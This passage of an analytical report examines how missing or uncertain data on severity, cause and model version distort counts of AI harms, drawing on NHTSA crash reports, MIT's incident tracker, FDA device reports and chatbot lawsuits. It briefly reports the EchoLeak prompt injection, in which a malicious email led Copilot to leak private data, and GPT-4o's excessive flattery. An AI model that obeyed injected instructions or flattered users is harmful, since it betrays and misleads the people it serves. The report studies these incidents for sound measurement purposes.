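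To group similar crashes, they next turned every category into a number and measured the distances between records. This gave "Unknown" a value on the same scale as "Fatality" and "Minor". If the software numbered the categories alphabetically, as common tools do, "Unknown" came right after "Serious", and the method treated crashes with unknown injuries as similar to crashes with serious ones.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) removes records marked "No Injuries Reported", marked "Unknown" or left blank to see which types of road are most common in more serious crashes. This treats unknown injury status as if no one had been hurt. It probably also makes city streets look more prominent among injury crashes than they are, because most of the unknowns are in Level 2 reports. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Level 2 crashes happen in cities far less often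 than automated driving crashes do. The paper's conclusions depend little on these counts, since it uses them only as background for choosing test scenarios and warns against reading them as estimates of risk.

### Blanks that look like low scores

When severity is recorded as "Unknown", an analyst can count the incidents with missing data. MIT's AI Incident Tracker hides these gaps, because its language model gives every incident a severity rating for every type of harm. Its *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 types of harm and five severity levels, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic", and "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type.

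The lowest severity rating, 1, covers at least three situations. The harm may have been real but tiny. That type of harm may have been irrelevant to the incident, as with an accident aboard an aircraft that the tracker rates 4 for physical harm and 1 for privacy. Or the harm may have been serious, but the journalists whose articles the model used didn't know about it or didn't mention it. Information is missing only in the last case, but the rating is the same in all three.

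This kind of default biases the share of severe incidents in a predictable direction. As before, let $p$ be the true share of severe incidents and $r_1$ the fraction of those whose severity the compilers discover. If they give every other incident a low score, the observed share is

$$p_{\text{obs}} = p\,r_1 .$$

Under default coding, the discovery rate for minor incidents doesn't affect the estimated share of severe incidents, because a minor incident gets a low score whether or not its severity is discovered. Complete-case analysis can overestimate or underestimate this share, but default coding always underestimates it unless raters also exaggerate some minor incidents. If the true share is 10% and the discovery rate for severe incidents, $r_1$, is 0.4, the database would show 4%. If more thorough reporting later raised $r_1$ to 0.8, the database would show 8%, and severe harm would appear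 to have doubled.

### Why environmental harm came both last and first

In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) used the tracker's ratings to help decide which harms deserve attention first. They used the version of 10 June 2026, which had 1,498 incidents and ten types of harm. Each incident has three ratings from 0 to 5 for each type of harm: "direct" for harm recorded as a direct result of the incident, "indirect" for secondary harm, and "inferred" for further harm that the incident information suggests. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) are rated 1 and only 10 are rated 5.

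Their first measure, called AIH, scores how far a harm's ratings lie towards the top of the scale. It is the area under a curve that plots the rank of each level against the cumulative share of incidents up to that level. Joining the points with straight lines gives

$$\text{AIH} = \sum_{j=0}^{5} f_j \, \frac{2j+1}{12},$$

where $f_j$ is the share of incidents with rating $j$. If every incident had a rating of 1, the score would be 3/12, or 0.25. Environmental harm scores 0.2499 for direct harm, 0.2499 for indirect and 0.2501 for inferred, the lowest of the ten harms each time.

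In this formula, each step up the scale adds the same one-sixth, although the paper presents AIH as a way to avoid assuming equal distances between levels. The choice of default can therefore change the score substantially. If the 1,166 incidents rated 1 for direct financial harm were rated 0 instead, the score would fall from 0.306 to 0.177, even though the actual harm would be the same.

The second type of measure is a concentration index, which is higher when incidents are bunched at a few severity levels. For each type of harm, Giudici and colleagues counted incidents in a table with five rows, for severity levels 1 to 5, and three columns, for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Their "distance-Gini" divides each column by its mean and averages the distances between rows. Their "volume-Gini" measures the same unevenness using the volumes that the rows span. Environmental harm ranks first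 on both indices.

To test whether this is just a result of the low ratings, suppose all 1,498 incidents had a rating of 1 in all three columns. One row would contain 1,498 three times and the other four would contain zeros. After division by the column means, the full row would be a distance of $5\sqrt{3}$ from each empty row. Counting those four pairs in both orders, the distance-Gini would be

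$$\frac{8 \times 5\sqrt{3}}{2 \times 3 \times 5^2} \approx 0.4619 .$$

The table compares this imaginary case with some of the published results.

| Harm | AIH, direct | Distance-Gini | Volume-Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every incident at level 1 (imaginary) | 0.2500 | 0.4619 | 0.6593 |
| Environmental | 0.2499 | 0.4612 | 0.6584 |
| Infrastructure | 0.2514 | 0.4592 | 0.6557 |
| Physical | 0.2730 | 0.4377 | 0.6258 |
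| Financial | 0.3063 | 0.3909 | 0.5423 |
| Malicious content | 0.3588 | 0.3592 | 0.4985 |

The ratings for environmental harm almost exactly match those of a category with no findings. The paper's figures imply that roughly 1,490 of the 1,498 incidents have a rating of 1 for it. Across all ten harms, the volume-Gini ranking is the reverse of the direct AIH ranking. The distance-Gini ranking is too, except that financial harm and differential treatment swap places. Most ratings in every category are 1, so any incident with a higher rating raises the severity score and makes the spread more even, which lowers the concentration index.

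The index also does not depend on which level the incidents are concentrated at. If all 1,498 incidents had caused catastrophic environmental harm, the distance-Gini would again be 0.4619.

Giudici and colleagues warn that high index values "do not by themselves indicate greater absolute severity", or that a harm is more common, affects more people or matters more to society. They advise using the index alongside AIH and other information about the incidents. They still suggest that the harms at the top of the index may warrant closer examination when people set priorities. For environmental harm, the only reason the ranking gives for closer examination is the lack of information. It might still be worthwhile, to find out whether environmental harm is rare in AI incidents or rarely reported.

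### Harms that are hard to score

Physical injuries are relatively easy to grade because hospitals and police do it routinely. No similar routine exists for loss of privacy, and only a bank or a victim may know how much money a fraud took. Rearranging the AIH formula gives the tracker's average severity rating as $6 \times \text{AIH} - 0.5$. For physical harm, this average barely changes between direct and inferred ratings, from 1.14 to 1.16. It rises from 1.37 to 1.60 for privacy, from 1.40 to 1.65 for civil rights and from 1.34 to 1.71 for financial harm. The ratings for these less visible harms thus depend more on what the language model infers. Malicious content is an exception, with an average of 1.65 for both, perhaps because the reports often describe the content itself.

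Harm may also occur long after the article that a rating is based on, as when someone whose data leaked suffers identity theft a year later. Other harm is spread across so many people or events that no single incident looks serious. MIT's tracker rates incidents one at a time and, according to its documentation, misses harm that builds up across many of them, such as the displacement of workers. A company that replaces 50 workers with software might get a low rating, and so might each of a thousand companies that did the same, even though together they would have replaced 50,000 workers.

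Knowing how many people were harmed would help an analyst judge severity, but databases often name a group instead. In MIT's data, the harmed parties in the first three incidents are "children", "warehouse-workers", and "airplane-passengers" with "airplane-crew". The data also include fields for the number of people, but Giudici and colleagues don't use them in either measure. An analyst who assumes one victim wherever the number is missing will understate harm most when the affected group is large and vaguely defined.

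NHTSA's severity field gives only the worst injury in each crash, so a crash that kills one person has the same entry as a crash that kills four. In its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, however, NHTSA used several sources to count people as well as crashes. The closing summary lists 32 crashes with injuries, in which 54 people were hurt, and 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died.

Even a completed severity field can be hard to interpret. IIHS told NHTSA it was unclear whether the injury levels in the crash reports follow the definitions police use. It also found that the narratives used "minor damage" for what seemed to range from a scratched bumper to a broken rear windshield.

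### Severity changes after the first report

A severity rating usually reflects what was known when it was recorded. In July 2025, a self-driving Tesla hit an SUV at 2 mph while turning, and the company reported "property damage only". Fortune (2026), citing Electrek, reported that Tesla later updated the entry to say that someone had gone to hospital. A researcher who had downloaded the data before the update would have counted the crash as causing no injuries.

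Most such revisions probably go upwards. The field holds the highest injury anyone has alleged, which NHTSA made explicit in 2023 by renaming it from "Highest Injury Severity" to "Highest Injury Severity Alleged" (*Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*). A new allegation can raise the entry, but lowering it requires someone to show that an earlier allegation was wrong. The field can therefore also overstate an injury if a claim is exaggerated.

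The rules for updating crash reports have loosened. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), companies used to have to submit an updated report within ten days if a crash involved a death, a trip to hospital or a vulnerable road user. Since June 2025, they have had to update a report only if they receive new information, and they have a month to do so. The change was meant to reduce paperwork, but it also removed a deadline for someone at the company to look at the case again.

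Because revisions take time, the records of the newest crashes in any release are the most likely to change, and some crashes are missing altogether. When Electrek added the latest release, its count for May 2026 rose by 139 crashes, to 207. A graph of severity over time can dip at the end just because injuries from the most recent months aren't in the data yet. Comparing crashes at the same age, for example by using only what companies had reported within three months of each crash, avoids this problem as long as the reporting rules stay the same.

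### Which way the bias runs

Companies probably record severe injuries in road crashes more often than minor ones, because police, insurers, lawyers and local reporters get involved after a death, and any of them may tell the manufacturer what happened. A crash is also reportable whenever someone is taken to hospital, so a company that reports a crash for that reason already knows someone was hurt.

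NHTSA's Autopilot investigation offers some support. Tesla submitted information on 31 of the 32 crashes with injuries and 11 of the 13 fatal ones, but on only 259 of all 467 crashes. Tesla may have had more to submit about crashes that hurt people. But NHTSA may instead have learned of injuries mainly where Tesla had submitted something, in which case some of the other 208 crashes also hurt people and nobody recorded it.

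Outside investigators add to the imbalance. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* matches Tesla's redacted reports to local news by city, month, vehicle and time of day. By October 2026 it had identified nine fatal crashes that the press had covered without mentioning driver assistance. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. The method works because local papers cover deaths, and investigators can't use it to find out whether a driver had a minor injury in a crash that the press didn't cover.

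The most severe cases can also go missing. In a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Markey and Blumenthal point out that a violent crash can destroy the equipment that transmits data to Tesla, so the company's automated system receives nothing. This has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. It mostly causes missing reports, not blank severity fields, because if Tesla later learns of such a crash from the police or the news, it will usually learn of the death at the same time. Electrek noticed that one fatal crash, in Vineland, New Jersey, was in the news but not in the federal data. The crash appeared in the next release, marked as fatal.

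Legal proceedings can keep details of severe cases secret for years, but for fatal crashes this secrecy hides the cause more than the severity. County prosecutors are reviewing a crash in Batavia, Illinois, that killed a passenger, and Tesla has video of it that the public hasn't seen. The federal report on the crash still lists the death.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for harms that no public official records independently. Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly freezes customers' accounts, and the bank settles on condition that the customers keep the amounts confidential. The bank has the most reason to insist on this when the losses are large, so severity would tend to be missing from the records of the worst cases. The same could happen with settlements over discrimination or leaked medical records.

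The 11% figure for serious or fatal Level 2 crashes is therefore probably too high, while a similar figure for financial or privacy harm could easily be too low. Giving unreported harm the lowest score, as MIT's database does, lowers the figure for financial or privacy harm further. An analyst who adjusts both figures in the same direction will make one of them less accurate.

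## When the cause of the harm is not established

Even when an incident's exact severity is known, an analyst needs to know whether AI caused the harm before adding it to a total. Establishing cause involves at least five separate questions, and a record may contain answers to only some of them.

### Five questions about cause

| Question | Example | What is established | What is not |
|---|---|---|---|
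| Was an AI system involved? | A report on a faulty medical device | The device and the fault | Whether the device uses AI |
| Was it active at the time? | The Katy crash | The car and the death | Whether driver assistance was controlling the car when it left the road |
| Would the harm have happened without it? | Strokes after surgery using TruDi, a navigation system with AI | The system was in use and the patients had strokes | Whether the AI contributed |
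| Which component failed? | EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant | A malicious email could make Copilot reveal private data | Why Copilot complied |
| Who was responsible? | A deepfake scam | The video was fake and the victim lost money | Who made the video, and with which tool |

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes lawsuits filed in Texas by two stroke victims, who allege that the AI in the TruDi system contributed to their injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which owns TruDi, replied that the reports sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) show only that the system was in use during an operation that went wrong. Integra is right that the reports prove no more than this, but they also don't rule out that the AI contributed.

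An AI incident can involve many failed components or none. Richards and colleagues describe research on the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. The researcher could identify 24 sources of risk, some technical and some organisational, because there had been official investigations, which most AI incidents never get. In a deepfake scam, the AI usually did what its user wanted, so no component failed, and a blank in the field for the failed component means "not applicable" rather than "unknown".

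A record can also include who was responsible while the earlier questions remain unanswered. For example, a company might settle a claim before anyone finds out which component failed or whether the harm would have happened anyway.

### Unrecognised causes and unproven ones

An incident never reaches an AI incident database if nobody recognises that AI played a part in the harm (the attribution filter). But if someone alleges that AI was to blame and nobody can prove it, the incident usually stays in the database. Contributors to the AI Incident Database need only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred.

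Crash data have the same asymmetry. A driver-assistance crash may be missing from NHTSA's data if the owner didn't mention that the system was on and the car kept no record of it. But an unverified complaint is enough to make a crash reportable.

Suppose AI causes 1,000 severe harms in a year, and people recognise its role in 300 of them but also blame it for 200 other severe harms it did not cause. The database then contains 500 severe harms, half the true number. An investigator who checks every record and removes the 200 false allegations will be left with 300, which is further from the true number. Checking records can only remove cases, because the 700 unrecognised harms are not in the database.

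Where AI's involvement is obvious, the total can be too high instead. If AI caused 100 harms, and people recognised 90 of them but wrongly blamed AI for another 200, the database would contain 290. Checking would then bring the count down to 90, which is closer to the true total. Harm from a chatbot whose transcripts a family can read may be closer to this case, while harm from a hidden credit-scoring model is probably closer to the first case.

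### Three ways to count

The formula for total harm multiplied each incident's harm by $a_i$, the fraction due to the AI system. If the AI either caused all the harm in an incident or none of it, $a_i$ is 1 or 0, but the analyst may not know which. One option is to use 1 for every allegation. Another is to use 1 for confirmed cases and 0 for the rest. The third is to use $w_i$, the probability that AI caused the harm, which gives an expected total of

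$$\sum_i w_i h_i .$$

The table applies these rules to two imaginary developers. Each incident involved one death.

| | Probability that AI caused the death | Developer A | Developer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation confirmed AI as the cause | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| AI was active, but the cause is disputed | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| One party blames AI, with no other evidence | 0.1 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
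| **Deaths, counting all allegations** | | **10** | **27** | **37** |
| **Deaths, counting only confirmed cases** | | **4** | **1** | **5** |
| **Deaths, weighted by probability** | | **5.4** | **6.0** | **11.4** |

The total number of deaths attributed to AI is 37, 5 or 11.4, depending on the counting rule. Developer B looks nearly three times as harmful as A if the analyst counts every allegation, but a quarter as harmful if only confirmed cases count. Counting only confirmed cases also rewards secrecy. B may have just one confirmed death because it releases fewer logs.

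Weighting uses more of the evidence, but someone has to choose the weights. If the probability for disputed cases were 0.3 instead of 0.5, A's total would be 5.0 and B's 4.8, which reverses their order. The weighted total can also look more precise than it is. If all six of B's disputed deaths depend on whether one software defect exists, AI caused either all six or none of them. B's expected total would still be 6.0, but the plausible totals would be around 3 and around 9.

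Drug regulators have long faced this problem. According to *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026), the FDA received more than two million reports of suspected drug side effects in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011. Judging whether the drug caused the reaction is one of the slowest parts of the work. The paper cites a test in which biomedical language models applied the Naranjo algorithm, a standard scoring method for these judgements. The best combination reached 63.3% agreement on the final causality category. If analysts weighted cases by category, more than a third would get a different weight depending on who or what rated them.

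### Crashes with an unknown type of automation

NHTSA's charts leave out a crash if the company's latest report lists the type of automation as "Unknown, see Narrative". In the downloadable data, crashes with no reported type are in a separate file called "Other". Someone who downloads only the files for automated driving and Level 2 driver assistance will miss them, however severe they were.

The narrative might answer the question, unless NHTSA has withheld it at the company's request. Vehicles with automated driving generally record crashes in more detail, so the unknowns probably include more Level 2 crashes. If so, the charts understate Level 2 crashes more than automated driving crashes. A crash can also move into or out of a chart when a company updates its report, even though the crash itself has not changed.

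Even where companies give a type, the way crashes are classified in the charts has changed over time. NHTSA used to identify automated driving crashes by whether the vehicle was equipped with such a system, and it now uses the system that was engaged before the crash. Some companies also used to report Level 2 systems as automated driving, or the reverse, and NHTSA is working with them to correct this. Anyone comparing older and newer charts could mistake these changes for a change in safety.

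### Reports on AI medical devices

The FDA's MAUDE database contains reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that reports involving AI are difficult to find because the naming system for devices has no codes specific to AI. Much of the screening for the study therefore had to be done by hand.

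Researchers also count different numbers of reports depending on which devices and years they include. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports between 2010 and 2023. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489, including 30 injuries and one death. *From model failure to system harm* cites a set of 266 reports, of which 16% described actual harm.

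Babic and colleagues compared how often four fields were missing for AI devices and for medical devices in general.

| Field | Missing, AI devices | Missing, devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the event | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be a mistake, because the paper's own counts for that field (509 blank and 101 marked "No information") come to 65% of 943. Even 65% is well above 43%. But 594 of the 943 reports concern two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, so the higher rates may reflect how those two manufacturers fill in forms more than anything about AI.

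These gaps prevent investigators from testing common explanations for AI failures. For example, a model can perform badly on patients unlike those in its training data, but nobody can check for this without knowing where the event happened. It is also hard to judge whether a reporter was qualified to blame the device without knowing their occupation. Manufacturers can't always fill these gaps later. In one case, a glucose monitor user refused to help the company troubleshoot.

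Completed fields can also mislead. Two reports were classified as deaths, and counting every allegation would include both. Both involved the glucose monitor, and both narratives indicate that the device was not to blame. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly came back negative and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an injury but, after investigating, attributed the error to a human analyst, not the software.

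Some failures can't be detected from any single report, however complete. If a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may not be an error, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But Babic and colleagues point out that if the device gave that estimate for each of 100 patients and only 30 had the disease, something would clearly be wrong.

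A missing cause can itself be a warning sign. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices and the problem codes assigned to them in MAUDE and in European safety notices. Of the 18 devices with the code "insufficient information", 9 had been recalled, compared with 34 of the other 885.

Much of this difference exists because a device can get the code only if it appears in one of the two databases, and 826 devices appear in neither. Among the 77 that appear in at least one, 9 of the 18 with the code were recalled (50%), compared with 12 of the 59 without it (20%). Devices with many reports also have more chances to receive the code. In the paper's statistical model, which adjusts for other characteristics, the code was associated with about three times the rate of recall, but the 95% interval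 for that ratio runs from 0.9 to 12.9. This evidence is too weak to treat "insufficient information" as a sign of a dangerous device, but it is a good reason not to assume that such reports are harmless.

### Known and potential causes

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy lets annotators record a best guess about a cause by labeling how certain they are of each entry. The entries cover what the system was for, how it worked and what technical failure led to the harm. Annotators use "known" for entries they are nearly certain of and "potential" for those they hold with above-average certainty (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022, *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*).

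In the first 41 incidents, 48.68% of the entries were known and 51.32% were potential. These figures include the system's goal, which news reports nearly always make clear. Each incident had on average 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes. Assuming every goal was known, only about 39% of the methods and failure causes were known.

The guesses are not independent, because annotators classify a new incident partly by looking up the methods and causes recorded for earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal. This is sensible for a single incident, but annotators may record a cause more often over time just because they suspected it in early cases. Counts of potential causes therefore partly reflect the annotators' expectations.

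The labels also don't show whether the harm would have happened without the AI. An annotator could be certain that a car's vision system misread a sign, and mark this as "known", even if the driver would have crashed anyway. A missing "known" label may only mean that no annotator has looked at the incident, because no taxonomy yet covers the whole database (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

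### What investigators need to explain an agent's actions

Incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as browsers and email, have more possible causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts these causes into three groups. System factors include the training data and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors include an unclear request or a web page with hidden malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. This term describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't assume a human-like mind. The paper also lists the evidence investigators need to distinguish between these causes.

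| Evidence | What it includes | What it can help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, material the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and the times | Whether a harmful instruction came from the user or from outside |
| System details | Exact versions and settings, records of changes, access to re-run the system | Whether an update introduced the fault |
| Tool information | Tool versions, permissions, errors, and the tool's state before and after | Whether the agent or the tool failed |

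In the EchoLeak case, researchers found that they could use a malicious email to extract private data from Copilot, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. The public record doesn't establish why Copilot followed the email's hidden instructions. Copilot may have mistaken them for the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These faults could need different fixes. To tell which occurred, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning. Even then they might not be sure, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

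Ezell and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor lack all three kinds of evidence. Developers have much of it but may not keep it for long. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. If a customer took two months to notice that an agent had made unauthorised payments, the logs might already be gone.

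Having the records doesn't guarantee finding the cause either. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company had full access to the system, but it could only suggest that several changes that had looked beneficial individually may have caused the problem in combination.

### A death after chatbot use

In lawsuits over suicides, the cause can remain disputed even when a detailed log exists. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him to take his own life. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argued that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had recurring suicidal thoughts years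 before he used it.

The family's lawyers dispute this account. The Decoder reports that they accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety, while OpenAI's lawyers argue that Raine disguised his intentions to get around warnings.

Neither of OpenAI's points settles whether he would have died without the chatbot. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have, but they could also have made him more vulnerable to harmful replies. The referrals are evidence that a safeguard worked repeatedly and that the subject kept coming up. Several parties each hold some of the evidence that could help answer the question.

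| Question | Useful evidence | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the chatbot involved, and when? | Complete chat history with times | OpenAI, and the family if they can open the account |
| Would he have died without it? | Medical history, messages to other people, accounts from those who knew him | Family, friends and doctors |
| Did a safeguard or design choice fail? | Model version, safety tests, records of changes | OpenAI |
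| Who was responsible? | All of the above, plus records of who approved the release | The court, if the parties produce them |

OpenAI said the family's complaint quoted only selected parts of the chats, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the court can weigh evidence that a database editor can't see. Other families have made parts of their children's chats public. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, the father of Mathias Habib, who died at 15, said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Counts like this can show which ideas recurred in a conversation, but not what effect it had.

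Comparing groups of people could give a rough probability of causation. Suppose that in a year, 10 out of 100,000 people who do not use a chatbot die by suicide, and 15 out of 100,000 people who use one but are otherwise at similar risk do. That is five more deaths among the users than we would expect, so the probability that the chatbot caused any given one of the 15 is at least a third.

The probability that the chatbot caused a given death could be higher, because chatbots might also prevent some deaths. If ten users would have died without the chatbot and it saved three of them, it must have caused eight of the 15 deaths, and the probability would be 8 in 15. Comparing actual deaths with expected deaths would require reliable death rates for similar users and non-users. Figures on how often people discuss self-harm with chatbots can't replace those rates.

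### Whether to record allegations early

Paeth and colleagues argue that uncertainty about causes should not stop people from reporting AI incidents, just as it has not stopped reporting in aviation or cybersecurity. When companies delete logs after a month, evidence can be lost while people wait for proof, but an early report may prompt someone to preserve it. Some causes also become apparent only when investigators compare many cases that are inconclusive individually. Proof may never come if it depends on companies volunteering information, which they rarely do.

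The main argument against early recording is that people will count allegations as established harm. The number of allegations can also rise for reasons unrelated to safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight lawsuits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. The states coordinated their suits and used the same lawyers, and large passages of the complaints are identical, so the eight suits are not independent pieces of evidence. Early reporting can also penalise careful companies. Babic and colleagues suggest that the two products with the most reports may have so many because their manufacturers are unusually diligent.

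Babic and colleagues want independent investigators to examine deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. That would prevent some false attributions, but it would delay warnings about harms the device did cause, and it would not help if the evidence was already gone. It is better to record the allegation at once and keep it separate from any finding about the cause. The two glucose monitor deaths are misleading because MAUDE's event type field offers only "death", "injury" and "malfunction". They would be much less misleading in a database that marked them as unrelated to the device.

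## When the model version and the amount of use are unknown

To tell whether an AI system is getting safer, we need to know the harm per unit of use for each version, $H_v/E_v$. Knowing how severe a harm was and what caused it is not enough, and incident records rarely identify the version.

### Why a product name does not identify a version

Most incident records name a product, such as ChatGPT, but companies often change the model a product uses without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced "deepseek-chat", a name programmers use to send requests to DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek used that name for ten successive releases in nineteen months. Someone who used "deepseek-chat" for six months before being harmed would have used about three of those releases, so listing a single version in the incident record would be wrong.

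Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that let other software use their models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions to programmers, but only two publish which dated version each general name currently points to. Seven also run a chatbot, and none of them discloses which dated version is answering. A chatbot user who reports an incident therefore can't give the exact version. Some services also route each request to one of several models, and no company in the sample discloses in its responses which model received the request.

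A business that builds on a model may add a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see), tools and filters, so the user is dealing with more than the model. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not, so "GPT-5" can behave differently on each. The date of an incident also may not identify the version, because services can retire the same model at different times. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon listed it as available until September.

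Some intermediaries may substitute a cheaper model for the one they advertise. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests a way to detect this from outside. In one test, the method flagged 78% of substitutions, but it also flagged 8% of cases where the model was the right one and only a randomness setting had changed slightly. Because the method sends new requests, it can't establish which model answered someone months ago.

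Even a dated version may not stay the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on how an AI evaluator influences other agents' preferences. The researchers ran it eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June, using the same dated version of GPT-4o. The effect was strong in May and exactly zero in every June run, and they concluded that OpenAI must have changed the model without saying so. A fault in the test could also produce eight zeros, so this is weaker evidence than DeepSeek's own release notes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites an older finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version.

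### The version field in the crash reports

Cars run identifiable software builds, so their versions should be easier to record. NHTSA's crash form originally had one version field, and since 2023 it has had separate fields for the system, hardware and software. In the public file, each has two companion columns, "Unk" for unknown and "CBI" for confidential business information. The software fields can look like this:

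| What the company did | Software version | Unk | CBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the version | The version number | Blank | Blank |
| Said it did not know | Blank | Y | Blank |
| Gave it but claimed confidentiality | "[REDACTED, MAY CONTAIN CONFIDENTIAL BUSINESS INFORMATION]" | Blank | Y |

With this design, an analyst can tell whether the company withheld the version or didn't know it. The notice in the last row means only that the company claimed confidentiality. NHTSA warns that it may not have ruled on the claim.

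Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues standing general order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021) explained that companies could make this claim from the start of the order. According to Electrek, Tesla, which files most of the driver-assistance reports, withholds the software version in nearly all of them. A company that didn't know the version when it first reported a crash doesn't have to add it later. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* list nine fields that companies must update when they learn something new, and version is not one of them.

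The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the withheld data. Tesla argued in court that releasing it would let competitors judge how well each version works and perhaps count the crashes linked to each system (Engadget, *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*). Safety researchers want the data for much the same purpose. In March 2026, a federal judge allowed NHTSA to withhold Tesla's version data and narratives, but found that the agency hadn't justified withholding other manufacturers' information (FOIA Advisor, *Court opinions*, 2026). The judge accepted that disclosing Tesla's hardware and software versions would cause competitive harm (Mealey's, *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records*, 2026).

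The Post had also argued that drivers can already see data about their own cars on a phone or touchscreen. The judge held that this didn't make the combined data public. But this access suggests that an investigator could sometimes get the version from a driver, if the car survived the crash and hasn't been updated since.

The usual remedy for data missing at random (MAR) fails for the version field, because Tesla has almost no complete records from which to estimate the rest. The field might still seem to be MAR, because whether the version is public depends mostly on the manufacturer, which every report names.

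### Rising counts from versions that are not getting worse

Suppose the old version of a chatbot causes 10 harms per million conversations and the new version causes 4. Both rates stay the same while total use triples and most of it moves to the new version.

| | Old version | New version | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, year 1 | 80 million | 20 million | 100 million |
| Harms, year 1 | 800 | 80 | 880 |
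| Conversations, year 2 | 60 million | 240 million | 300 million |
| Harms, year 2 | 600 | 960 | 1,560 |
| **Harms per million, both years** | **10** | **4** | **8.8, then 5.2** |

Harms rise by 77%, although neither version has become more dangerous and most people are using the safer one. If both versions had become 10% safer in the second year, the count would still have risen, to 1,404. A database that recorded every harm but not the model version would show only the increase.

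Dividing by total conversations corrects the impression in this example, since the combined rate falls from 8.8 to 5.2 per million. It doesn't always work, because the combined rate is an average of the versions' rates, weighted by how much people use each one:

$$\frac{H}{E} = \sum_v \frac{E_v}{E} \times \frac{H_v}{E_v}.$$

The weights can change in the other direction. Suppose users hand more of their tasks to an agent version that can spend their money, and its share of tasks grows from 10% to 50%. Over the same period, the plain chatbot's rate falls from 2 harms per million tasks to 1.5, and the agent's falls from 20 to 15. The combined rate still more than doubles, from 3.8 to 8.25. The average task has become riskier, as the combined rate correctly indicates, even though the separate rates show that the developer's changes to each version are working.

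Recording the model version in each incident report is of limited use unless the usage figures are also broken down by version. In year 2 of the table, the new version caused 960 harms and the old one 600. An analyst who had only those counts and the total of 300 million conversations could easily conclude that the new version was worse, though it caused less than half as many harms per conversation.

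### When records name some versions more often

Journalists are probably more likely to name a model's version when it is new, and to write only "ChatGPT" or "Gemini" later. If the records for year 2 include the version for 60% of the new version's incidents and 20% of the old one's, the analyst sees 576 harms from the new version and 120 from the old. Dividing by the correct exposures gives 2.4 harms per million conversations for the new version and 2.0 for the old. The new version therefore appears 20% more dangerous than the old one, although its true rate is 60% lower.

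A version's reputation can have the same effect. After the publicity about GPT-4o's flattery, lawyers and reporters had more reason to check whether GPT-4o was involved in a case than to identify an obscure model's version. Suppose two versions each cause 100 harms over the same amount of use. If the records name the notorious version in 90 of its cases and the other version in 30, the notorious one will seem three times as dangerous.

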